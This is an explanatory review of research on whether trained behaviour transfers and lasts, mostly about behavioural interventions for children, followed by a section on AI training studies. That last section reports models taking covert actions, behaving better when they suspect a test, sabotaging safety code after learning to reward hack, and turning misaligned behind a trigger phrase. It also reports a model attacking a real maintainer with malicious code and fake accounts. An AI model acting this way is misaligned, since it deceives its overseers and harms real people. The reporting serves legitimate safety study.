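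*A follow-up study of early intensive behavioral intervention program for children*, a group study by Mounzer, Stenhoff and colleagues (2023), measured 66 autistic children in Syria three years after they had left a program. Positive effects continued in several areas, including everyday living skills and autism symptoms, but one scale suggested that social skills might have declined. A single conclusion about whether gains lasted would hide that difference. Schooling, family life and growing up can also raise or lower scores over three years, so a long follow-up needs a record of what the children did in the meantime.

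### Suspending the rewards during treatment

Researchers can learn something about durability before treatment ends. In *An Evaluation of Persistence of Treatment Effects During Long-Term Treatment of Destructive Behavior*, Wacker, Harding and colleagues (2011) ran tests during the treatment of eight young children who behaved destructively at least partly to get out of tasks. The children learned to complete part of a task and then touch a card to get a short break.

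The researchers ran extinction probes before the treatment and at intervals during it. In these sessions, a child got no break for working, touching the card or destructive behavior. The treatment continued until, in these probes, the children kept up the appropriate behavior and their destructive behavior no longer returned to its baseline level.

The ordinary treatment sessions could not have shown this. A child who touches the card calmly in the second month and in the tenth will have the same score, because the card works both times. But if the card stopped working, he might start throwing things immediately in the second month and carry on with his task in the tenth. The difference matters to his parents because sooner or later a babysitter or a substitute teacher will ignore the card for a morning.

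A short extinction probe is still a poor substitute for a follow-up a year later. The child may have learned from earlier probes that the breaks always come back, so he has good reason to be patient. The probes may also make the behavior more durable by getting him used to going without a reward, as partial reinforcement does. The results would then reflect both the treatment and the repeated probing, and another child who receives only the treatment may do worse.

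### The level at which teaching stops

Any claim that a skill was lost compares a later score with an earlier one, often from when the teacher decided to stop teaching. The rule for stopping is called a mastery criterion, for example 90% correct in two sessions in a row. McDougale and colleagues reviewed 157 articles from 2015 to 2017 that reported on teaching a skill. Where researchers used a percentage of correct trials, they most often chose 90% and two sessions. In 26% of the articles, the researchers gave no criterion, so a reader who learns that the skill "was maintained" doesn't know what level of skill that was. In a survey by Richling and colleagues, practitioners most often chose 80% and three sessions, and many had taken their rule from a supervisor.

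Several experiments suggest that stricter mastery criteria produce better maintenance. McDougale and colleagues describe one by Richling, Williams and Carr, who taught different skills to people with developmental disabilities until they reached 80%, 90% or 100% correct in three sessions. Skills taught to 80% did not last well, those taught to 90% lasted inconsistently, and those taught to 100% lasted best. But Fuller and Fienup found good maintenance with a criterion of 90% in one session. Their sessions had 20 trials instead of 10, and unlike Richling and colleagues, they did not report adding new material after a child mastered a set. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

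Longino and colleagues (2022) found that skills taught to a mastery criterion of 90% or 100% lasted best, for up to a month, while those taught to 80% deteriorated. They suggest that 90% may be enough when the teacher starts with a lot of help and gradually reduces it. Studies of academic tasks are less consistent. Lincoln (2018) notes in *Making Use of Mastery Criteria* that some found high criteria necessary, while others found that low ones worked just as well.

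In *Systematic review of acquisition mastery criteria and statistical analysis*, Wong and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern across three years of published studies. Higher criteria were associated with better maintenance and better generalization. The pattern therefore extends beyond a few laboratories, but the review can't show that higher criteria caused the better outcomes. Researchers may set high criteria for easy skills, or those who set high criteria may also teach more carefully. The experiments are better evidence of a cause because the researchers assigned the criterion for each skill.

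Together, these experiments are good evidence that an 80% criterion is often too low for the kinds of skills they studied, but they don't establish 90% or 100% as a safe general rule. A child taught to a higher criterion usually gets more practice, so the effects of the criterion and the amount of practice are hard to separate.

When a criterion is lenient, part of the apparent loss after training may not be real. Ramos (2025), in *MIEBL*, calculates the probability that a student who meets a criterion has really reached that level. If a student gets 9 out of 10 trials right, the probability that the true level is at least 90% is only 0.44, and the best estimate of that level is 86%. Ten out of ten raises the probability to 0.86. These figures depend on what one assumes about the student's level before the test. If every level from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely, the probability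 for 9 out of 10 is only about 0.30. On either assumption, a researcher who treats the student as having started at 90% will probably overestimate the later loss.

Stopping at the first good score makes this worse. Suppose a boy names picture cards correctly 80% of the time and never gets any better or worse. His teacher stops as soon as he scores at least 9 out of 10:

chance in any one session = (10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2) + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

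chance of at least one such session in five = 1 − (1 − 0.38)⁵ ≈ 0.91

He will very probably "master" the cards within a week. A month later he will score about 80%, as he always has, and the teacher will conclude that he has forgotten some of them.

Requiring three good sessions in a row would be a much better guard, because the boy with the picture cards has only about a 5% chance of managing that in any particular three sessions. This requirement may matter less when each session is longer. Ramos cites a study by Schneider and colleagues that used 15 trials per session and a 90% criterion, and that found similar maintenance whether students had to meet the criterion once or three times. The boy would get at least 14 of 15 trials right only about 17% of the time.

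A researcher measuring loss can avoid most of this problem by taking new measurements after teaching stops and using all of them as the starting point. Keeping only the good ones would bring the problem back.

An overall percentage can hide a weak skill here too, as it would have for the street crossers. Suppose the cards show four animals, with five trials each, and the boy gets 18 out of 20 right. He has met a 90% criterion. But if both mistakes were on the camel, he named it correctly only three times out of five, and it would not be surprising if he later failed to name camels.

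### What a few successful checks can prove

Suppose a girl has learned to stop at the curb before crossing a road. A researcher checks three times during the following year, and she stops each time. She could still have failed to stop many times between the visits, so the three successes don't establish that she has kept the skill.

To see how many, let *f* be the chance that she fails to stop on any given occasion, and assume that the checks are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance that she passes all *n* checks is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

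(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If her failure rate were any higher than this, she would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing every check.

| Independent checks, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

With three checks, the researcher can't rule out that the girl walks straight into the road more than half the time. That is unlikely, especially if she stopped reliably at the end of training, but the follow-up does little to exclude it. When *n*, the number of checks, is larger, the upper bound on how often she fails to stop is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so reducing it to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many checks.

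The number of checks needed depends on how serious a failure would be. If Nora stays silent in one discussion out of ten, it matters little. But if a girl crosses two roads a day, a 1% failure rate means she steps out without stopping about once every 50 days. Showing that her failure rate is no higher than 1% would take 300 checks without a failure, or nearly six years of weekly checks.

The table is also too optimistic, because repeated checks on one person are rarely independent. Suppose the girl has good days, when she always stops, and bad days, when she is tired or upset and never does. One day in five is bad, so she fails 20% of the time overall. The researcher visits on three days and watches 20 crossings each day. If all three are good days, she records 60 successes out of 60:

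chance of 60 successes with good and bad days = 0.8³ ≈ 0.51

chance of 60 successes if the crossings were independent = 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0000015

The 60 crossings amount to only three independent checks, one for each day, so the upper bound is still 63%. Treating the crossings as independent would give a bound of about 5%, which is far too low. Ramos's calculation makes the same assumption. Teachers often pause between trials so that one answer doesn't influence the next, but a short pause doesn't stop a bad day from affecting all of that day's trials.

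Checks on separate days may not be independent either. The girl may stop at every check because her aunt walks beside her that year, or because the observer always comes on a quiet Tuesday. If her aunt is the reason, ten more successes after the first add little information about what the girl would do alone. The researcher can make the checks more informative by varying the day, the road and the companion, and by not announcing the visits.

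The formula is also valid only if the failure rate stays the same, and researchers run follow-ups to find out whether it changes. Thirty successes in the first month provide very little evidence about the second year. If a researcher can make only 30 checks, she will learn more about durability by spreading them over two years, though less about any particular month.

The same formula applies to how well a finding generalizes to other children. If three children all keep a skill for a year, the upper bound on the share of similar children who would lose it is 63%. Checking one of the three 300 times would not change that bound.

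## How often have published studies measured transfer and durability, and what did they find?

*Applied Behavior Analysis in Children and Youth with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Gitimoghaddam, Chichkine and colleagues, 2022) found some measure of generalization in 31% of 770 records of behavioral studies of autistic children, and some follow-up in 41%. The records came from 709 articles published between 1977 and 2020, and articles with several experiments were split into separate records.

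The reviewers included studies whether or not they had measured either outcome, so the figures are a rough guide to the field as a whole. A study presumably counted if it had any generalization measure, even a single probe with no baseline. The reviewers who coded the articles agreed about 80% of the time, and 55% of the records came from one journal, the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*.

In other reviews, the share of studies that measured generalization ranges from 8% to 96%. Much of this spread comes from how the reviewers chose their studies, though fields also differ.

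### Reviews of the early research

Stokes and Baer's 1977 paper drew on about 270 studies. In about 135 of them, researchers trained a behavior and then looked for transfer or persistence without doing anything to promote it. Roughly 90% of these studies reported success.

Stokes and Baer chose the 270 studies because they were relevant to generalization, so their paper does not show how often researchers across the field measured it in the 1970s. A study that only trained a child in one room would have been left out. In *Generalization and Maintenance of Preschool Children's Social Skills*, Chandler, Lubeck and Fowler (1992) searched 22 journals from 1976 to 1990 for studies that had assessed generalization, so their review gives no rate for the whole field either. This selection suited their purpose, which was to compare the practices of the most and least successful studies.

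Keeley, Shemberg and Carbonell (1976), in *Operant Clinical Intervention*, reviewed treatment studies regardless of what they had measured. Of 146 studies from the early 1970s, only 8 (about 5%) reported hard data from at least six months after treatment ended. Six months is a demanding standard, and a study with a good follow-up at three months would not have counted.

In *The Technical Drift of Applied Behavior Analysis*, Hayes, Rincover and Solnick (1980) rated experimental articles from the first ten volumes of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which had published Baer, Wolf and Risley's call for behavior changes that last and spread. Over time, researchers paid more attention to maintenance but measured other forms of generality less often.

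### Self-monitoring in the classroom

The same split appears in later research on self-monitoring, in which pupils regularly record whether they are working. Hughes and colleagues' 1991 review of self-management research included 11 studies that used self-monitoring. Four assessed generalization and two assessed maintenance.

Sulu, Martella and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *Investigating the Effects of Self-Monitoring Interventions with Students with Disabilities*. They reviewed 24 single-case studies from 2011 to early 2021 that used self-monitoring to keep pupils on task. Studies did not have to measure maintenance or generalization to be included. Twelve assessed maintenance and only two assessed generalization.

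| Self-monitoring studies | Measured generalization | Measured maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, 1991 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Sulu and colleagues, 2022 | 2 of 24 (8%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |

The numbers are small and the two teams searched differently, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Part of the explanation may be that maintenance is easier to measure than transfer. A researcher can measure maintenance by returning to the same classroom with the same observers, but to measure transfer she needs a second teacher who will let her observe, preferably before the training starts.

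Whether a study measures maintenance also seems to depend on its design. According to the review's descriptions of individual studies, 4 of the 12 that used ABAB or a close variant had a maintenance measure, compared with 7 of the 8 that used a multiple-probe design. This difference makes sense because researchers tend to choose ABAB for behavior they expect to fade when the intervention stops. The descriptions list 13 studies with maintenance measures in total, although the text of the review says 12.

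### Daily living skills and reading

*A Meta-Analysis of Self-Management Interventions in Teaching Daily Living Skills* (Aydin, Sulu and Ari-Arat, 2024) covers 15 single-case studies that taught autistic people skills such as cooking, cleaning and brushing their teeth. The search included journal articles from 1980 to August 2023 and was later extended to dissertations. Five studies measured generalization, always to a new setting, and seven measured maintenance. These counts include three studies that measured both, so six measured neither.

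Surprisingly few studies tested transfer, even though someone who can wash dishes only in a school kitchen is not much more independent at home. But researchers did the training in about half of the studies, and they may not have had easy access to people's homes.

The figures are similar in reading research. *The effect of self-determination interventions on reading outcomes* (Aljufayr, Alsultan and Alasmari, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, from 1982 to 2025, of teaching middle and high school students with learning disabilities to set goals, question themselves or monitor their own reading. Of the 12 single-case studies, six measured maintenance and four measured generalization, mostly to new texts.

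### A higher figure for prosocial skills

Arredulfo and colleagues found 74 articles on teaching prosocial skills, the earliest from 1976, and 55 of them (74%) assessed generalization, maintenance or both. This rate is much higher than in the other reviews of skills training. But they searched for the name of a prosocial skill together with the word "generalization" or "maintenance", so they were unlikely to find articles that never mentioned either outcome. The rate for all research on prosocial skills is therefore probably lower. Strikingly, 19 of the articles assessed neither outcome, even though they turned up in this search.

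The article also contains a mistake that matters for anyone who wants to quote it. It says that 46 of the 55 articles, or 88%, measured both outcomes. In fact 46 of 55 is 84%, and 46 can't be the number that measured both. Elsewhere the article gives 46 as the number that assessed generalization and also as the number that assessed maintenance. If the same 46 articles had done both, only 46 would have assessed either outcome, not 55. The number that did both follows from the other figures:

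both = 46 + 46 − 55 = 37

So about 67% of the 55 articles, or half of the original 74, measured both generalization and maintenance. This assumes the two counts of 46 are correct, which seems likely because they fit the total of 55.

The authors also report that the gap between the number of articles on prosocial skills and the number that assess generalization or maintenance has widened over the past 13 years. Researchers have known for half a century that they should measure these outcomes, but newer studies of prosocial skills still often leave them out.

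### A field that nearly always tests transfer

Studies of speech therapy for primary progressive aphasia have measured generalization and maintenance much more often. People with this condition gradually lose language because of a brain disease, and therapists often help them practice finding words. In *Behavioral Treatment for Speech and Language in Primary Progressive Aphasia*, Wauters, Croot and colleagues (2023) found 103 studies published between 1994 and May 2021, but none of people diagnosed with a related disorder, primary progressive apraxia of speech. They judged 45 of the 103 to be of higher quality, including 29 studies of individual participants and 16 group studies. Of these 45 studies, 43 tested generalization and 38 tested maintenance.

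Studies in this field clearly measure transfer fairly often, probably in part because testing it takes little extra work. A therapist who has taught someone to name 20 pictures can test them on 20 others in the same session.

Another reason is that untrained words can serve as a control. If the patient improves on the practiced words but not on the others, the therapy is a more likely cause than the patient having a good day. A study needed a comparison or control to count as higher quality, and untrained words were a common choice, so the reviewers' selection rule favored studies that had measured them. Researchers could also report the same scores as a test of generalization. Using the same words for both purposes again raises the problem that Kazdin and Kopel described, because improvement in the untrained words is good for the patient but weakens the control.

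Naming new pictures in the clinic is a narrow kind of transfer. Some of the studies also measured conversation or the use of words at home, but the total of 43 includes studies with any generalization measure, even standard language tests. A family can therefore learn less from that total than it might expect about whether someone will find the right words at dinner.

### How far "rarely measured" is true

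The table brings the recent counts together. Its third column shows whether the way reviewers chose studies made these measures more likely.

| Review | Studies counted | Did selection favor these measures? | Generalization | Maintenance or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitimoghaddam and colleagues | 770 records on autism, 1977–2020 | No | 31% | 41% |
| Sulu and colleagues | 24 on staying on task, 2011–2021 | No | 8% | 50% |
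| Aydin and colleagues | 15 on daily living skills, searched from 1980 | No | 33% | 47% |
| Aljufayr and colleagues | 12 single-case studies on reading, 1982–2025 | No | 33% | 50% |
| Arredulfo and colleagues | 74 on prosocial skills, from 1976 | Yes, through the search words | 62% | 62% |
| Wauters and colleagues | 45 higher-quality studies of aphasia, 1994–2021 | Yes, through the need for a control | 96% | 84% |

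In the four reviews that did not favor studies with these measures, at most a third of studies tested transfer, and between 41% and 50% tested durability. Tests of transfer were rare in the self-monitoring studies, as were follow-ups of six months or more in the early 1970s.

The four reviews are not fully independent, because the same study, such as one of an autistic child learning to cook, could appear in more than one review. They also focus on children and people with disabilities. None shows clearly whether practice has improved since the 1970s, because the early reviewers counted different things.

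### Studies that don't need these measures

Some studies don't need a generalization probe or a follow-up. Researchers who want to know which of two teaching methods works faster, for example, can find out in the training setting alone. About 29% of the records in the large autism review were comparisons of this kind, but they don't explain the low overall figures. Among the 551 records on the effects of a treatment, 41% had a follow-up and 31% had a generalization measure, the same percentages as in the review overall.

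A few of the missing follow-ups may also be from studies in which the treatment produced no improvement to maintain. In the same review, records that reported an improvement had a follow-up more often than the average record did. The share ranged from 47% for some types of outcome to 100% for autism symptoms. This explanation fits generalization less well, because only 24% to 29% of the records with improvements in problem behavior, everyday living skills or cognitive skills had tested for it.

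Researchers may also have little reason to test generalization when they train a behavior in the only place where it is needed, such as teaching a boy to put on his coat at his own front door. This reason applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A pupil who learns to stay on task in one classroom, for example, will have a different teacher next year and probably has several already.

Leaving out these measures is perhaps most justified in a first test of a new procedure, because it makes sense to find out whether a treatment works at all before spending months on follow-ups. Such a study can be excellent as long as its authors claim only that the treatment changed behavior during the sessions. If they recommend it to schools, they need to know whether behavior also changes outside the sessions and whether the change lasts after the sessions end.

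### What the studies found

Studies that measured transfer or durability mostly report success, more consistently for durability. Of the 12 self-monitoring studies with a maintenance measure, nine had positive results, two mixed and one negative. In both studies that tested generalization, the pupils did not stay on task any better in the other setting.

The aphasia studies show a smaller difference in the same direction. Of the 38 that tested maintenance, 34 (89%) found it, compared with 34 (79%) of the 43 that tested generalization. *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention* (Esposito, Fadda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers taught autistic children and adolescents to understand other people's feelings and points of view, or taught them related social skills. Many participants learned these skills, but the reviewers report problems with both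 maintenance and generalization. In one study, three adolescents learned to offer help with tasks such as screwing the top onto a jar. They still offered help at later checks, but not with new tasks.

These results are less favorable than the 90% success rate among Stokes and Baer's 135 studies. Despite that rate, Stokes and Baer wrote their paper to persuade researchers to plan for transfer rather than assume it would happen.

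### One success among several participants

Wauters and colleagues counted a study of individual participants as positive if at least one of them improved. Suppose that a treatment transfers for one person in three. A study with a single participant then has a 33% chance of being positive, but a study with three participants has a much better one:

chance that at least one of three succeeds = 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

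With five participants, the chance rises to about 87%, even though the treatment is no better and most participants still don't benefit outside the trained task.

The reviewers noticed this problem and also counted participants in the 29 single-subject studies. Their list of results shows that 22 of these studies (76%) found generalization in at least one person. But of the 53 participants who had improved on what they practiced, only 33 (62%) showed any generalization. Of the 46 participants with maintenance results, 39 (85%) showed maintenance. The share of participants, rather than the share of studies, is the relevant figure for a patient deciding whether to start therapy.

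Even the 62% may be generous, because improvement on any one generalization measure was enough. Suppose that a treatment never transfers, and that each measure has a 5% chance of seeming to improve through luck. A study with three participants and four measures each has 12 chances to find something:

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

This calculation assumes the measures are independent, but tests of the same person's language usually aren't, so the real risk would be lower. Even so, a single success is weaker evidence when a study includes more measures.

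### Better than baseline can still be a large loss

Reviewers also have to decide what to compare follow-up scores with. Aydin and colleagues compared them with baseline scores, using a statistic called Tau-U. The simplest form of Tau-U pairs every baseline score with every later score, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the later score is worse from the share in which it is better. A value of 1 means that every later score was better than every baseline score.

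Imagine a boy who completes 10% of the steps for washing dishes in each of three baseline sessions and 90% by the end of training. Two follow-up sessions give 20% each. All six pairs show an improvement:

Tau-U = (6 − 0) / 6 = 1

share of the gain kept = (20 − 10) / (90 − 10) ≈ 0.13

A participant can get a perfect score for maintenance after losing most of what he learned, because the score only compares his performance with baseline. So the values Aydin and colleagues found, from 0.94 to 1 for maintenance and from 0.92 to 1 for generalization, do not by themselves show that people kept or transferred most of their skill. They also used a second statistic that accounts for each study's target level. It was moderate to high for the four maintenance studies where they could calculate it, so a large loss is unlikely in those. Sulu and colleagues also used baseline as their standard, so a positive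 result meant that every participant was still doing better than before the training.

Hong, Kawaminami and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 studies that used tablet computers to teach autistic people, and compared maintenance with both baseline and training. The difference from baseline was large and the difference from training was small. Together, these results suggest that people kept most of their gains. However, about half of the studies did not report how long after training the researchers measured maintenance, so it is hard to know how long the skills lasted.

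Comparing later scores only with the training level can also mislead when the training itself had no effect. Aljufayr and colleagues counted a generalization effect if a student did as well in the new condition as during training, and they report three such effects in three opportunities. But one of the three comes from a study in which they had found no effect of training, so there was no demonstrated gain in reading to transfer.

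### Early checks and few of them

In the self-monitoring review, five of the 12 maintenance assessments began as soon as pupils reached the required level, and the longest reported delay was three months. These assessments are useful for testing whether pupils can carry on without the program for a while, but they can't show whether pupils still stay on task the next school year.

In the reading review, maintenance may have depended on the delay before it was measured. Across five studies with graphs of maintenance, students kept their level in 15 of 19 opportunities (79%). All four failures came from the one study that checked after more than three months, where students kept their level in 2 of 6 opportunities. They did so in all 13 opportunities in the other four studies, three of which measured maintenance within six weeks and one of which did not give a clear time.

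One study is limited evidence, especially when its training produced an effect in only 4 of 6 opportunities to begin with. But nearly all of the evidence behind the 79% average comes from short or unreported delays, even though the average gives the impression that reading gains usually last.

Most of the follow-ups also include few measurements. In five of the seven daily-living studies with maintenance data, the researchers took two measurements per participant, and in another they took one. In Hong and colleagues' review, fewer than a third of the studies had more than three data points in each generalization and maintenance condition. A participant could do well on a few measurements and still fail often at other times. In most of the prosocial articles, the presence of an experimenter may also have raised the scores.

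### Failures that nobody reports

Published studies may also overstate how well treatments work because disappointing results go unpublished. *Publication Bias in Studies of an Applied Behavior-Analytic Intervention* (Sham and Smith, 2014) compared 21 published single-case studies with 10 unpublished dissertations, all on pivotal response treatment, a play-based therapy for autistic children. The percentage of treatment scores that were better than the best baseline score was on average 22 percentage points higher in the published studies (95% confidence interval 4 to 38 points).

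The treatment still appeared to work with the dissertations included. The published studies and the dissertations used similar methods, so it is less likely that the students had done worse research. But the interval is wide, and the comparison covers only one treatment. It also concerns how well training worked, not whether its effects transferred or lasted.

In *A Survey of Publication Practices of Single-Case Design Researchers* (2016), Shadish, Zelinsky and colleagues showed researchers made-up results with effects of different sizes. The researchers were more likely to submit a study with large effects, and more likely to recommend accepting one when they acted as reviewers. Between 4% and 15% said they would drop one or two cases from a study with a small effect before submitting it. The true share could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this.

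Dropping a case is serious in this kind of research. If a skill transfers for two of four children, leaving out one of the failures raises the success rate from 50% to 67%, and leaving out both raises it to 100%.

Researchers publish some failures of transfer. Nine of the 43 aphasia studies that tested generalization found none, and both self-monitoring studies reported that the pupils' improvement did not carry over. But in all 45 of the higher-quality aphasia studies, at least one participant or group improved at what they had practiced. Researchers can apparently publish a failure to transfer as long as the training itself worked. If so, the bias against publishing disappointing results may be weaker for transfer than for the direct effect of training.

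There is a reason to suspect the opposite, though. A researcher who finds no main effect has nothing to publish, whereas one who finds no transfer can leave out the probes and publish the rest. Nobody reading the article would know that the probes had ever taken place. Suppose that 100 research teams train a skill and 60 of them test whether it transfers. It does in 30 cases and doesn't in the other 30, and 20 of the disappointed teams leave the test out of their articles:

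| | Teams that tested transfer | Successes among the tests |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| What readers see | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

In this example, the same omissions make tests of transfer look rarer and more often successful than they were. Nobody knows how common such omissions are. They would matter less if researchers published their plans, including every planned probe and follow-up, before starting a study, because readers could then check which results were missing.

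## How do AI developers test whether trained dispositions hold outside training?

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further to try to give it trained dispositions, which are tendencies such as honesty or respect for the limits of a task. They may show it good answers, or let it produce its own and reinforce those that a person or an automatic check scores highly. The range of inputs and situations from which they draw the training examples is called the training distribution.

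To test for transfer, developers give the model situations unlike its training examples and compare it with a copy saved before the training. This avoids several problems that therapists face when they test a child before and after treatment. Both copies can take the same test, neither has grown older or practiced in the meantime, and developers can repeat the test hundreds of times. But it can be hard to tell how different a test is from the training, and a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

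### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, trained the models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then compared each model with its earlier version on 26 tests covering more than 180 situations unlike the training data.

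| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

OpenAI also tested o3 on difficult situations resembling real use of its products. There, the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%:

reduction on the 26 tests = (13 − 0.4) / 13 ≈ 97%

reduction in situations resembling real use = (31.4 − 14.2) / 31.4 ≈ 55%

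The two sets of tests measured slightly different behavior, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the training clearly transferred to both, and someone who saw only the first result would probably expect too much of the model in everyday use.

The researchers also checked whether evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement. Models like o3 write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. There, the models often noted that the situation might be a test of their alignment, or whether they act as their developers intend. The researchers changed the passages about being tested and let the models continue from there. Covert actions became less common when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it described the situation as real.

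This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It shows that awareness affects the behavior, but not how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% it explains. The researchers could not rule it out as a partial cause. A therapist has a similar problem when a child greets people only while the therapist is watching. The therapist can leave the playground, but a developer can't easily remove every sign of a test.

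### Good behavior in chats but not in tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a clearer failure of transfer in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a model asked to fix a program may make the automatic checks report success while the program is still broken.

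The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding exercises that Anthropic uses. As they expected, it learned to cheat on the exercises. But it also misbehaved in ways they hadn't trained, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Preventing the model from cheating in training also prevented the wider misbehavior, so the coding exercises alone didn't cause it.

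The researchers then gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools such as a code editor. If Anthropic had tested it only in conversation, the safety training would have looked like a success.

Chat-like prompts may have controlled the good behavior much as the red bracelet controlled Robert's vocal sounds. The researchers also found that safety training worked better with more varied prompts, which fits this explanation and makes it less likely that the model was unable to learn to behave well in agentic tasks.

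### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Developers also need to know whether training has changed behavior that they wanted to leave alone. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

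On eight selected questions, the newly trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. Neither of two comparison models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for a security class, showed the same broad misalignment. So the insecure code was not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the model was supplying it to people who didn't know it was insecure.

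In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present but rarely when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

Later researchers have disagreed about how common this spread is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, citing work from 2025. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Both belonged to families with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models tended to show more of it.

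Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially changes the amount of misalignment measured in the same answers. It also notes that a common measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that gives a dangerous medical answer may have become malicious or just worse at medicine. The paper therefore pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same kind and reports ability and coherence alongside misalignment.

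In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. Two research teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by asking different questions.

### Ten dispositions that transferred

The results are more encouraging in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). The failures included deception, making up facts, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

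For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They never saw the benchmark questions themselves. The researchers also kept back another benchmark whose existence the agents didn't know about. They measured progress on each one as the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

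If the untrained model scores 40% and the trained one 70%, training has closed 30 of the 60 points between the untrained score and 100%, a share of 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method can't do well by fixing the problem in only some situations.

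On the benchmarks that the agents tried to improve, the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). On the benchmark they never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the training had no effect there and each comparison were a coin toss, that would be very unlikely:

chance of ten improvements out of ten = (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

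This is good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the original benchmarks. But a model can beat its untrained version and still fail often, so the size of the gain also matters. For a typical failure, the agents tested about 150 methods and the researchers reported the best one, so luck probably inflated the scores used to choose it. Luck did not inflate the hidden benchmark result in the same way, because the researchers had ranked the methods without using that benchmark.

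The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which another AI model creates a situation, talks to the model under test and scores the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure. The researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods for this comparison, so it is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, whose scores they had used to pick among the leading methods.

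They also repeated the training on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and again found improvements on the hidden benchmark. Each larger model is a new subject, so this is evidence about generality across models, not about how far one model's disposition extends.

The training may have transferred because the agents targeted more than one benchmark. When they tried to improve only one, the result did not generalize. Stokes, Baer and Jackson found a similar pattern when a second trainer joined the greeting lessons, though a new benchmark is a much larger change than a new person.

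### An unplanned test on the real internet

Researchers had planned the situations in all of these tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, learned by accident how some models behaved toward people outside a test. It had given them a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs.

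Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic, which developed Mythos 5, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

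During the run, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If the model had good reason to believe this, the attack would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people. AISI therefore replayed the situation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

When the record of its work on a long task becomes too long, a model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the internet connection was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and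 about what the exercise allowed.

With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

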